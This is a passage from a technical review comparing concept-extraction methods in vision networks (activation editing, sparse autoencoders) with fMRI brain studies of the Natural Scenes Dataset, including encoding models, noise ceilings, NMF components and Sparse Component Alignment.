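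The same experiment supports a stronger reply, because activations from a really altered image are by definition ones that an image can produce. If editing activations gives the same answer as editing pixels, the range is less of a concern. In the main comparison, RCAV ordered 92% of pairs correctly and TCAV 45%, where guessing would give 50%. (In three other layers, TCAV reached 68–70%.)

The agreement was much weaker for clothing images with artificial textures, where RCAV ordered only 64% of pairs correctly. Pfau and colleagues attribute this to the concept's geometry. By their measure, a single direction near the output captured 84% of the change that contrast caused in the tissue network, but only 44% of the change that texture caused in the clothing network. A smaller step would not solve this. They trained the clothing network on blends of images, which tends to make a network behave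 more regularly outside its training data, so a network trained without blending might do worse.

Researchers can also limit the edits themselves. Doumanoglou and colleagues replace a concept's strength with a value observed in real patches, such as its average in patches that contain the concept. While learning directions, they also set negative activations to zero when the next layer normally receives none. These measures keep each strength within its normal range, but the combination may still be unusual, such as a normal amount of "boat" in a patch of desert.

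If editing a model's activations corrects its errors, the change is harder to dismiss as a side effect of activations that no real image would produce. Doumanoglou and colleagues subtracted a watermark's encoding direction from a chess-piece classifier's activations, and accuracy on watermarked images nearly doubled. An edit that merely disrupted the network would more likely have lowered accuracy.

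But a successful edit does not prove that the network itself uses the learned concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by editing facts in Gemma. To make the model place Paris in Japan, they computed the codes for "Paris" and "Tokyo", copied selected entries from the second to the first, and converted the result back into activations. A good edit changes the country but not other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris. On a score combining both requirements, normally trained BatchTopK SAEs reached about 0.72–0.74, and SAEs with a random dictionary reached 0.57–0.62. The method learns which entries to copy, and it can often combine even random directions into the necessary change because it has tens of thousands to choose from. An edit is therefore better evidence for a concept if the same procedure fails with random directions.

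It is also difficult to tell from an edit where the network processes a concept. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of removing information about parts of speech from an early layer of a language network, which would hurt performance even if the network only used that information several layers later.

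## How brain imaging studies fit and read out concepts

Neuroscientists look for concepts in the brain with many of the methods used on vision models, but they can't read or edit brain activity as freely as a network's. They show people photographs or films, make noisy recordings of the brain's response, and fit models to those recordings.

### What fMRI measures

Active brain tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the change. The scanner divides the brain into small volumes called voxels. According to the US National Science Foundation, each voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so other populations in the same voxel can mask the signal from a small population that responds to one kind of image. A voxel's signal is therefore more like an average over many units of a neural network than the activation of a single unit.

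Most of the studies below use the Natural Scenes Dataset. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* describes its design. Eight people each viewed 9,000–10,000 colour photographs from COCO over 30–40 sessions in a 7-tesla scanner, with voxels 1.8 mm wide. Each photograph appeared for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap, while participants looked at its centre and did a memory task. Only 1,000 of the images were shown to all participants. Each participant was meant to see each of their images three times, and *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* analyses only the four people who completed every trial.

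After preprocessing, each showing of an image gives one response per voxel. The data form a matrix with one row per image and one column per voxel, like the matrix A of a network's activations.

### Voxelwise encoding models

An encoding model predicts these responses from features of the image. In the form that *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* sets out, a researcher first describes every image with a list of features x₁, x₂ and so on, then fits a separate function for each voxel. The function is usually a weighted sum:

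ŷ = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

To avoid fitting the noise, researchers usually use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ(b₁² + b₂² + …),

where y is the measured response, the first sum runs over images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty also affects how the model splits weight between features that occur together. Suppose a voxel responds to dogs with a strength of 2 and doesn't respond to leashes, but dogs and leashes always appear together in the training images. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) for "dog" and "leash" all predict the training responses perfectly, but their penalties are 4λ, 2λ and 4λ. Ridge regression therefore gives the two features equal weights, just below 1. For a dog without a leash, the model then predicts a response of about 1, half the true value.

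Researchers test the model on images left out of the fitting, usually by correlating its predictions with the measured responses. If the predictions succeed, some of the information in the features is also encoded in that part of the brain, according to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025). In the example, this conclusion holds for the pair of features but not for "leash" alone. *From Contrasts to Representations* points out that each additional participant serves as a replication, because researchers fit these models to each person separately.

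### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model cannot predict measurement noise, which limits the score any model could achieve on a given voxel. This limit is called the noise ceiling. *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network* assumes that the measured signal is the true response plus normally distributed noise with a mean of zero.

Suppose a voxel's true responses have a variance of 1 across images, and each measurement adds noise with a variance of 3. Averaging three showings of each image reduces the noise variance to 3/3 = 1. The true responses account for 1/(1 + 1) = 50% of the variance in the averages, so a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the averages. With only one showing, the true responses would account for 25% of the variance, and a perfect model's correlation would be 0.50. In practice, researchers estimate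 the noise from how much responses to the same image differ between showings.

A model with a correlation of 0.50 on the averaged data reaches 71% of the ceiling when measured by correlation, but it explains 25% of the variance, which is half of what a perfect model could explain.

### Features named in advance

In *A continuous semantic space*, Huth, Nishimoto and colleagues (2012) fitted a model to each voxel, using features that people could already name. Participants watched hours of movie trailers, according to Gallant Lab's *pycortex WebGL MRI viewer*, and the features recorded which of 1,705 categories of objects and actions were present. Each voxel therefore had 1,705 weights, one per category.

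Huth and colleagues then applied PCA to the weights to find a few dimensions along which the voxels' preferences varied. The researchers expected the brain to arrange categories in a continuous space, because people can name far more categories than there could plausibly be separate brain areas. They found that preferences changed gradually across much of the cortex, including areas outside the visual system, in a similar arrangement in different people.

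This reverses the order of the encode-then-decode approach, because the algorithm starts with named categories and learns dimensions from the weights fitted to them. Each dimension must therefore be a combination of the 1,705 categories. The individual weights are also hard to interpret because, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain, a feature's weight depends on which other features the model includes.

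### Components learned from the responses

Researchers can instead factorise the responses without describing the images. In *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022) argued that testing chosen categories cannot show how prominent those categories are in the visual cortex, or reveal others that nobody has thought to look for. They factorised responses to thousands of photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset using NMF, as Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024) explain in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*. In the notation A ≈ UV, each column of U contains one component's responses to all the images, and the corresponding row of V contains its weights in all the voxels.

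Factorisation can reveal a population that never dominates a voxel. Suppose three voxels contain different mixtures of neurons that respond to faces and neurons that respond to food:

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a face | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Response to food | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Every voxel responds most strongly to faces, so a search for voxels that respond most strongly to food would find none. But the two rows are not multiples of each other, so the factorisation needs two components to reproduce them.

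Khosla and colleagues recovered components for faces, places, bodies and words, which earlier studies had all associated with particular brain regions. They also found an unexpected component that responded strongly to food. Its response to an image correlated closely with how prominent the food was.

*Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also reported food responses, identifying two food-selective regions with consistent results across eight people. Fang and colleagues count three papers with this finding, all based on the Natural Scenes Dataset. The papers' agreement shows that the finding holds across different methods, but not that it would hold for other photographs.

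*Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* instead interprets the responses as reflecting objects that people grasp and use in familiar ways, which would include both food and tools. None of the three studies reported selectivity for tools, although scissors and cutlery are among the labelled objects in the photographs. One study suggested that it may have missed tools because it examined the underside of the visual cortex, whereas responses to tools are often most distinctive on the side. The lack of a tool component in these analyses is therefore weak evidence against the grasping explanation.

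### Naming patterns automatically

Khosla and colleagues had a handful of components to interpret. Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025), in *BrainExplore*, extended the approach to tens of thousands, with a procedure similar to those for naming a network's learned concepts:

1. For each brain region and each participant, they decomposed the responses with PCA, NMF, SAEs and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components whose strengths are statistically independent.
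2. For the patterns whose top images were most alike, a vision-language model captioned the top images, and a language model proposed 5–10 names.
3. They merged similar names into a list of about 1,300. For each photograph, CLIP selected the 300 most plausible names, and a vision-language model checked these individually. It then checked the accepted names again with a different prompt.
4. A name's score for a pattern is the share of the pattern's top 0.2% of images to which the name applies, with an upward adjustment for rare names.

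About 10,000 measured responses per person is a small number for fitting large dictionaries. Wasserman and colleagues therefore used a network trained to predict brain responses from images, and added its predictions for about 120,000 photographs that no participant had seen. The table shows how many names scored above a threshold for at least one pattern, averaged over eight people:

| Method | Above 0.5, measured responses only | Above 0.5, with predictions | Above 0.8, with predictions |
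|---|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 | 15 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 | 11 |
| NMF | 19 | 61 | 10 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 | 34 |
| SAE | 104 | 219 | 51 |
| SAE and ICA together | 105 | 250 | 58 |

With measured responses alone, PCA, NMF and ICA matched fewer names than single voxels did. SAEs matched more than twice as many as single voxels. SAEs also supplied more candidate patterns than the other decompositions, which gives each name more chances to match. To limit lucky matches, Wasserman and colleagues chose the best matches on one half of the images and reported scores on the other half. Even with the best combination, about four-fifths of the names had no match above 0.5, although the names had come from patterns of this kind.

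A score of 0.5 is also modest. The adjustment for rare names can double a score, so a rare name could reach 0.5 when it applies to only a quarter of the top images. When predicted responses are included, they make up half of each score.

Wasserman and colleagues scored the average activity of whole regions, and some results agreed with earlier work. A face-selective region matched people and faces, and place-selective regions matched indoor and outdoor scenes. New patterns included surfing, tennis and tooth brushing in a body-selective region, and landscapes and stone buildings in a place-selective one. The researchers say targeted experiments are needed to confirm the new patterns.

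### Reading brain responses through CLIP

Another approach translates brain responses into an existing network's representation. In *Finding Shared Decodable Concepts and their Negations in the Brain*, Efird, Zylberberg and colleagues (2024) trained a linear decoder for each of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Each decoder predicts CLIP's 512-number vector for a photograph from that person's brain responses to it.

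Efird and colleagues used only voxels with a noise ceiling above 8% of the variance, which left between 6,772 and 18,692 voxels per person. They recalculated the noise ceilings from the training images only, because the dataset's creators had used all the images, including the test images. Choosing voxels with the original ceilings would have let the test data influence the model.

A linear decoder gives each voxel 512 weights, which together have the form of a CLIP vector. Efird and colleagues treated this vector as the voxel's concept and grouped voxels with similar vectors, requiring each group to include voxels from at least four people. They found 9 to 14 groups, depending on how similar the vectors had to be. For each group, they examined the test images whose decoded vectors were most similar to the group's average vector and those most similar to its opposite.

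The opposite images sometimes changed the interpretation. For one group, most of the best-fitting images showed food, but some showed no food and were vividly coloured. The opposite images were all greyscale. Efird and colleagues concluded that this group may respond to any colourful image. The result shows how easily a response to colour can be mistaken for a response to food in these photographs. It doesn't refute Khosla and colleagues' food component, because the two may involve different neurons. For a face group, the opposite images often showed people whose faces were hidden or turned away. Other groups corresponded to legs, hands, repeated objects, and horizontal or vertical lines.

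The vectors are decoding weights, which is a weakness because Haufe and colleagues showed that such weights can be large even for a measurement that carries no signal. A voxel could therefore join the "hands" group because it helps cancel noise in other voxels. Agreement between people makes accidental groupings less likely, but it would not remove an error that recurs in everyone.

### Prototypes from a vision network

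Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026), in *Prototypes of the Mind*, learned concepts from a network and then used them to predict brain responses. They fitted 1,000 concepts, which they call prototypes, to DINOv3's patch embeddings for COCO photographs. The code for each image location assigns positive weights, summing to one, to the 128 most similar prototypes. They trained the model to predict the next patch's features from the current and earlier patches, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct the patch it receives. A second model takes a weighted average of the codes over the image, with a learned weight for each location, and predicts every voxel's response as a weighted sum of the prototypes.

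Predictions from the prototypes had an average correlation of 0.394 with the measured responses across eight brain regions, compared with 0.338 for predictions made directly from DINOv3's activations. The prototypes' correlation is 70% of the noise ceiling, which corresponds to roughly half of the explainable variance. Another group's more complex transformer model reached 0.448. The gain over DINOv3's activations may come partly from the layers that Chen and colleagues trained between DINOv3 and the prototypes, so it isn't necessarily evidence that the prototypes match the brain's own concepts.

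The prototypes with the largest weights usually matched what was already known about each region, such as close-up faces for a face-selective region. In a word-selective region, however, many of the top prototypes showed food. Chen and colleagues suggest that these images share fine, repeated patterns with written text. For one participant, the four most heavily weighted prototypes achieved 52% of the full model's correlation, and the top 64 achieved 79%.

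Chen and colleagues also compared their prototypes with the learned concepts of an SAE fitted to DINOv3. They displayed example images for the five most heavily weighted prototypes or SAE concepts in three regions:

| Region | Top prototypes | Top SAE concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective | Close-up faces | A mixture of text and faces |
| Body-selective | Sports scenes | Close-up faces, or animals that are hardly moving |
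| Place-selective | Scenes | Mostly outdoor scenes |

They conclude that prototypes characterise regions better than the SAE does. This evidence is weaker than a numerical comparison because it depends on judging example images. A mixed list doesn't prove that the SAE's concepts are poor, since a region may respond to both text and faces. They also state that prototypes predict brain responses better, but their tables of prediction scores contain no results for the SAE.

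### Brains and networks side by side

These studies go through the same steps as studies of networks, but with different material at each one:

| | Vision network | Brain imaging |
|---|---|---|
| What one measurement is | The exact activation of one unit | Blood-oxygen change in a voxel with hundreds of thousands of neurons |
| Noise | None, if the image and network stay the same | Responses differ each time the image appears |
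| Images | Over a million, often with hundreds of vectors each | About 10,000 per person |
| Test of repeatability | Refit with another random seed | Repeat with another person |
| Intervention | Change the image or the activations | Change the image |

Noise and the small number of images limit how fine a dictionary can be. Each brain response is also measured for a whole photograph, so a decomposition doesn't by itself show which part of the photograph a component responds to.

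The two tests of repeatability also answer different questions. Two seeds analyse the same activations, so any disagreement comes from the method. Two people have different brains, and most of the photographs they saw were different, so disagreement between them can be real. In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman and colleagues measured how many of a region's interpretable names recurred across groups of people:

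| Region | Two people | Four people | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body-selective (extrastriate body area) | 0.84* | 0.72* | 0.61* |
| Face-selective (fusiform face area) | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.42* |
| Place-selective (parahippocampal place area) | 0.75 | 0.58* | 0.44* |
| Place-selective (retrosplenial cortex) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

An asterisk marks an overlap significantly higher than a chance baseline. In the fusiform face area, the overlap of 0.73 between two people was not significantly above chance. In the retrosplenial cortex, the overlap was not significantly above chance for any group size.

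The random seed also affects decoders trained on brain data. Efird and colleagues trained each person's decoder 50 times from different starting values and averaged the weights, which made their groups clearer and more consistent. Averaging works because each weight belongs to the same voxel and CLIP dimension in every run, whereas the concepts learned in two SAE dictionaries have no fixed correspondence.

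The largest difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that fMRI only records activity, so a researcher can't use it to remove a concept from the brain and observe what the person then sees. He and colleagues therefore class causal manipulation separately from encoding and decoding models. Showing people different images tests what causes a response, but not how later brain areas use it.

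### What successful decoding shows

If a linear decoder can tell cats from dogs using brain responses to new photographs, this shows that a later stage of processing could read the difference, as a linear probe does for a network. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against concluding much more.

If a decoder uses a brain region's activity to tell cats from dogs and is right 70% of the time, the errors may come from measurement noise, even if the region separates the two animals perfectly, or from real overlap in its activity for them. A probe on a network doesn't have this ambiguity, because the network's activations are read without measurement noise.

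Even if a decoder can identify which of two animals was shown, that doesn't show which property it uses. It might rely on the shape of the ears or the shape of the eyes. To find out, Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest training the decoder on ordinary photographs, then testing it on artificial images that have only some of the features that distinguish the two animals.

Success on new photographs of the same kind as the training images supports a claim about only that kind of photograph. A broader claim requires success on a different kind of image, such as drawings.

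More ambitious decoders reconstruct the image that a person saw, often with a generative model trained on photographs. The model can add realistic details that the brain responses did not contain. A convincing window in a reconstructed room, for example, may come from the model's training on other rooms, so the researcher has to compare the reconstruction with the original photograph.

A decoder that identifies the stimulus works backwards from the brain's response to the image, so it does not model how the brain processes that image. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make an exception for decoders that predict a person's own judgements, including their mistakes and reaction times. These decoders run in the same direction as the brain's processing, from activity to behaviour, so they can serve as rough models of it.

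### Counterfactual images

Encoding and decoding models can both confuse a concept with whatever accompanies it. In May 2026, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, in *From Activation to Specificity*, introduced BrainTRACE, a test for this problem. For each of 260 concepts, it uses three kinds of image:

- Generated pictures of the concept, such as a person surfing.
- Pictures of related things without the concept, such as a beach or a man fishing.
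- Edited versions of the first set that remove or replace the concept and leave the rest as it was.

A network predicts each voxel's response to these images. BrainTRACE compares the response to the concept with the responses to the ten related images that activate the voxel most. It also compares the response to each picture of the concept with the response to the edited version of that picture that activates the voxel most. The specificity score is the average of the two differences.

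Suppose a voxel's average response is 2.0 to surfing, 2.3 to the most activating related images, and 1.5 to the most activating edits. The differences are −0.3 and 0.5, so the specificity score, their mean, is 0.1. A positive score counts as evidence that the voxel is specific to surfing, even though it responds more strongly to some related scenes.

Golbari and colleagues first tested regions chosen with MindSimulator, an earlier method that selects voxels with strong predicted responses to a concept. In one participant, 73.4% of the concepts had regions with a high response but a negative specificity score, which they call false positives. Surfing was one example, and they suggest its region responded to water, people or posture. When they instead selected voxels by specificity and withheld concepts that failed on the training images, false positives fell to 23% and the share of concepts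 that passed rose from 26.6% to 38.7%.

These percentages appear to be shares of all the concepts. If so, the new method returned a region for 61.7% of them, and 37% of those regions (23/61.7) still failed the test on new images.

Some of the failures may come from the test images rather than from errors about the brain. Because the score uses the negative images that activate a voxel most, a single edit that leaves part of the concept visible can give a low score to a voxel that is selective for that concept. The remaining failures often involved concepts such as sky and reflections, and Golbari and colleagues found that in many of these cases the pictures of related things still contained the concept.

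The larger limitation is that nobody viewed the edited images in a scanner. Measured responses were available only for photographs already in the Natural Scenes Dataset, some showing the concept and others related things. The table gives average differences for each method's 50 best concepts in four people, using regions of 100 voxels:

| Method for choosing voxels | Related images, predicted responses | Related images, measured responses | Edited images, predicted responses |
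|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest response | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| MindSimulator | −0.44 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| MindSimulator with image filtering | −0.26 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| BrainTRACE | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

BrainTRACE's advantage also appears in measured responses, which is the best evidence that it finds more specific regions. However, MindSimulator's difference is negative for predicted responses and positive for measured ones. The generated images may be a harder test, but since the predicted and measured results disagree, the 73.4% figure might be lower if people had viewed all the images in a scanner.

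### When a network's concepts reappear as the brain's

Vision networks enter most of these studies somewhere:

| Study | What the algorithm decomposes or groups | Where a network enters |
|---|---|---|
| Khosla and colleagues | Measured brain responses | Not in the factorisation |
| Wasserman and colleagues | Measured and predicted brain responses | Predicts responses, then names and labels patterns |
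| Efird and colleagues | Weights that translate brain responses into CLIP vectors | Supplies the space in which voxels are compared |
| Chen and colleagues | DINOv3's activations | Supplies all the concepts |
| Golbari and colleagues | Nothing, because the concepts are chosen in advance | Predicts responses to new and edited images |

Decomposing predicted brain responses can make an argument circular. Suppose a linear model predicts brain responses from a network's activations F as FB, where B is a matrix of weights. Every pattern in FB is a weighted sum of the network's activations. A researcher who decomposes the predictions and finds a "surfing" pattern may have found a concept of the network that fitting to the brain data merely reweighted. A property that the brain represents but the network does not will be missing from the predictions, or something correlated with it will take its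 place.

A network that represents warm colours but not food can still predict the response of a voxel that responds only to food, if food and warm colours are correlated across the photographs. If their correlation is 0.8 and both have a variance of 1, the best linear prediction of the voxel's response is 0.8 times the amount of warm colour. This prediction correlates at 0.8 with the true response, even on new photographs of the same kind. Decomposing the predicted responses would then return a colour component, although the voxel responds only to food. Generating more predictions from the network would not expose this error, but measuring the voxel's response to greyscale photographs of food would.

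A network predicted about 12 of every 13 responses in *BrainExplore*'s enlarged dataset. Adding these predictions raised the number of names that ICA matched from 11 to 207. The gain could come from more data and less noise, or from regularities of the network itself. The SAE matched 104 names using measured responses alone, which is safer evidence, although CLIP and a vision-language model were still used to determine which names applied to which images.

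The prototype study's test of interventions has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues increased the prototypes with the largest weights for face-selective regions, generated new images from the altered codes, and predicted the brain's responses to them. The relative increase in predicted response was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for randomly chosen prototypes. For body-selective regions, the figures were 0.61 and 0.16. But the model that predicted these responses had also assigned the weights used to choose the prototypes. The test therefore shows that the image generator preserves the change and that the model detects it, but it doesn't show that a person's brain would respond the same way.

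Accurate prediction of measured responses does not settle the matter either. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe what they call the feature fallacy, in which a researcher treats a model's success as evidence for its particular features. Suppose a voxel's response is f₁ + f₂, where f₁ is the amount of "face" and f₂ the amount of "hand". A researcher could replace these features with

g₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and g₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2.

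The response is then √2 × g₁, so the new features predict it equally well. The ridge penalty is also the same for both descriptions, since 1² + 1² = (√2)² = 2. We therefore cannot use the fit to choose "face" and "hand" over two mixtures that nobody would name.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their prototypes may not correspond to anything the brain uses. A researcher can avoid assuming that the brain uses the network's concepts by decomposing the measured brain responses and the network's activations separately, then comparing the results, as in Sparse Component Alignment.

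## Where brains and networks represent different concepts

A network can predict a brain region's responses and still divide images into different concepts. This may be true of the higher visual cortex, where neuroscientists distinguish three streams. The ventral stream supports object recognition, the dorsal stream guides actions such as reaching, and the lateral stream processes motion and social information. Yet networks trained only on photographs predict responses in all three about equally well. In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) asked how one model could fit three such different streams. They suspected that the usual measures of fit miss some of the differences.

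### Measures that ignore the axes

One common way to compare a brain with a network is linear prediction, which predicts each voxel's response from a weighted sum of the network's activations. Another is representational similarity analysis (RSA). For every pair of images, a researcher measures how much the two responses differ in the brain and how much they differ in the network. The score is the correlation between these two lists of differences. Both lists have one entry per pair of images, so the brain and the network can have different numbers of units.

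Neither measure depends on which concepts have their own units. Suppose network 1 has one unit for faces and one for food. Network 2 has the same activations rotated by about 37 degrees, so its units respond to 0.8 × face − 0.6 × food and 0.6 × face + 0.8 × food:

| Photograph | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | (−0.2, 1.1) |
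| 4 | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

Photographs 1 and 4 are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart in both networks, and the other five distances also match. Distance-based RSA therefore gives a perfect score. Linear prediction is also perfect, because 0.8 times network 2's first unit plus 0.6 times its second equals the amount of face. But neither unit in network 2 responds only to faces or only to food.

Marvi and colleagues computed RSA from correlations between response patterns. These correlations are only approximately invariant to rotation, because a correlation subtracts each pattern's average over all units, and a rotation can change that average.

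The rotation matters only if some later stage cannot combine all the units freely. Marvi and colleagues argue that the brain has this limit, because its wiring lets a neuron receive input from only a small part of an earlier area. A concept spread over thousands of units would be harder to read than one confined to a few.

There is also evidence that the axes are not arbitrary. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) describes how to test this by gradually rotating one system's axes and measuring how well its units still match another system's. If the original axes were arbitrary, rotation would not affect the match. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that, in such a test on language models, rotation generally reduced the models' agreement with each other and with fMRI responses to language. In almost every comparison, the original axes matched better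 than randomly rotated ones but worse than the best possible ones.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a possible reason for such agreement. It proves that if two networks are small enough for a sufficiently hard task, and a linear transformation relates their activations in adjacent layers, then their individual units must match too. Large vision networks may not be small enough for the theorem to apply.

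### Components in the three streams

Marvi and colleagues factorised the responses of each stream separately, using the four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset who completed every session. They used a Bayesian version of NMF, which assumes from the start that small component responses and small voxel weights are more likely than large ones. If the assumed distribution is exponential with rate 1, for example, a value of 0 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as a value of 2. The method therefore favours sparse components. By their measure, standard NMF produced almost no sparsity in either the responses or the weights.

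They used 20 components, a number based on an earlier analysis of the ventral stream, and reported similar results with 10 to 30. Because the algorithm is random, they ran it 50 times for each person, discarded components that did not recur, grouped the rest into 20 clusters and took the median of each. They then looked for components that responded similarly in all four people to the 1,000 images everyone had seen.

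To check their interpretations, they compared each component's responses with people's ratings of the same images. For example, 125 online participants rated images from 1 to 7 on questions such as how much motion was occurring. Ratings for the ventral components came from an earlier project. The table gives the correlations between ratings and responses:

| Stream | Components |
|---|---|
| Ventral | Faces (0.80), bodies (0.70), scenes (0.63), food (0.60), text (0.44) |
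| Lateral | Implied motion (0.66), group interactions (0.45), hand actions (0.45), things within reach (0.31), scenes (0.30) |
| Dorsal | Implied motion (0.43), scenes (0.39) |

The names for the ventral components are the most secure, and they match what Khosla and colleagues found earlier. "Scenes" is a weak description of the lateral component, because a correlation of 0.30 means that the ratings account for only 9% of the variation in its responses. The dorsal names are also uncertain. In their discussion, Marvi and colleagues list group interactions, not implied motion, as the second dorsal component.

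They then applied the same factorisation to the activations of six networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, using the same images. Some of the networks were trained with labels and some without. Their components responded to categories such as faces, scenes, words and various animals, and the images that activated a component generally looked alike. The components did not differ notably between designs or training methods. The components of an untrained AlexNet seemed to respond to simpler visual features.

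### Sparse Component Alignment

To compare these components between brains and networks, Marvi and colleagues developed Sparse Component Alignment (SCA):

1. For each run of the factorisation, find the component that responds most strongly to each image.
2. Give a pair of images a 1 if they have the same strongest component, and a 0 otherwise.
3. Average these values over the 50 runs, which gives the fraction of runs in which the two images had the same strongest component.
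4. Do this for both systems, and calculate the correlation between their two lists of averages.

The four photographs above show why SCA is sensitive to rotation. For simplicity, treat each unit as a component. In network 1, photographs 1 and 2 activate the face unit most, and photographs 3 and 4 activate the food unit most. In network 2, photograph 1 activates the first unit most and the other three activate the second. The values for the six pairs are:

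| Pair | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Network 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between the two rows is exactly zero, although RSA and linear prediction both give perfect scores. Marvi and colleagues likewise found in simulations with known components that larger rotations lowered SCA more, while RSA similarity between the rotated and original data stayed high.

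They report detailed scores for AlexNet and say that the other networks showed similar patterns:

| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Linear prediction, untrained network | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| SCA | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

Linear prediction scored highest for the dorsal stream, and its scores for the ventral and lateral streams were almost identical. With SCA, the ventral score was about four times the lateral score and three times the dorsal score. The lateral and dorsal scores were close to those of an untrained network. Marvi and colleagues conclude that networks trained on images share the ventral stream's axes and match that stream much better than the other two.

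The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. RSA largely ignores rotation, yet it still gives the ventral stream a score more than 1.5 times as high as the other two streams, so differences in axes cannot explain the whole gap. SCA's ventral score of 0.187 is low in absolute terms. When Marvi and colleagues paired the brain's components with the network's one to one, the similarity was only modest in all three streams. The ventral stream's advantage therefore depends partly on SCA comparing which images have the same strongest component.

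When linear prediction and RSA were repeated with component responses instead of individual voxels and units, the results changed somewhat but did not fully reproduce the SCA pattern. The factorisation alone therefore does not explain that pattern.

### Comparing one concept at a time

SCA reduces a comparison to one number, so it does not show which concepts differ. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, address this problem for pairs of networks. They learn concepts from one network and try to predict the strength of each one from the other network's activations. In their example, these activations predict a "sky background" concept well but a "bluejay tail" concept poorly. A researcher can then look at the images where the prediction is too high or too low.

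Comparing only the images that activate a concept most can be misleading, because two networks can agree on those images and have unrelated responses to all the others. Comparing a network with a brain using only a few example images could cause the same problem.

*Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) compares brains and networks by named property. Its score measures how much the two disagree about changes along a property, relative to shuffled data, so a lower score is better. Animacy, or whether something is living, had the best score, averaging 0.39 across five people. Five other main properties averaged between 0.52 and 0.72. Properties describing whether people can hold or ride an object, and whether it is made of metal or natural materials, scored about 0.73–0.74. Each property has its own shuffled baseline, so the scores do not compare the absolute size of the mismatches. Still, two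 of the poorly matched properties concern action, which is notable because the dorsal stream helps guide action.

### Visual and semantic dimensions

Researchers can also compare networks with people by using judgements of similarity instead of brain imaging. *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) used 4.7 million judgements in which people saw images of three objects and picked the odd one out. The images covered 1,854 kinds of object.

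They simulated the same task with VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each set of three images, they multiplied each pair's activations unit by unit and summed the products. The pair with the largest total counted as the most similar, and the third image was the odd one out.

An invented example shows how the strength of a property affects the choice. Suppose a layer has units for round, orange-coloured and edible:

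| Object | Round | Orange-coloured | Edible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Basketball | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Banana | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The orange and the basketball score 2, the orange and the banana score 1, and the basketball and the banana score 0. The banana is the odd one out. If edible things had a strength of 2 in the last column, the orange and the banana would score 4, and the basketball would be the odd one out.

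From each set of choices, Mahner and colleagues learned a small number of sparse, non-negative dimensions that predicted the choices, 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16. Two members of their laboratory, who did not know which dimensions came from people, rated each as visual (such as "round"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear. The raters agreed 82% of the time, and a third person settled the rest.

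Most human dimensions were semantic, while the network had a much larger share of visual and mixed ones. The same bias appeared in four other networks. It was smaller in CLIP, which learns from captions, and larger in VGG-16's earlier layers than in its later ones. Vectors learned from text alone predicted semantic dimensions better than visual ones, which supports the ratings.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave a correlation of 0.55 between people and VGG-16. The best-matched pairs of human and network dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, but even they could differ in meaning. In one pair that seemed to represent animals, the human dimension was consistently high for animals, while the network dimension was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and some natural objects. Another network dimension seemed to represent string but also responded to objects that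 were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

Mahner and colleagues had found no sign of this problem when they examined the network by itself. They highlighted the relevant parts of images, generated images that activated a dimension strongly, and changed colours, shapes and backgrounds. The results largely fitted the names people had given the dimensions. They found the differences only by comparing the network's dimensions directly with human ones.

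People who pick the odd one out can use everything they know about the objects, including what the objects are for, so this study does not show that the human visual cortex is mainly semantic. Mahner and colleagues note that people might still recognise objects mainly by visual properties, as networks seem to do. They argue that even then, the networks would be poor models of the knowledge people use to judge similarity.

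### Dimensions that many networks share

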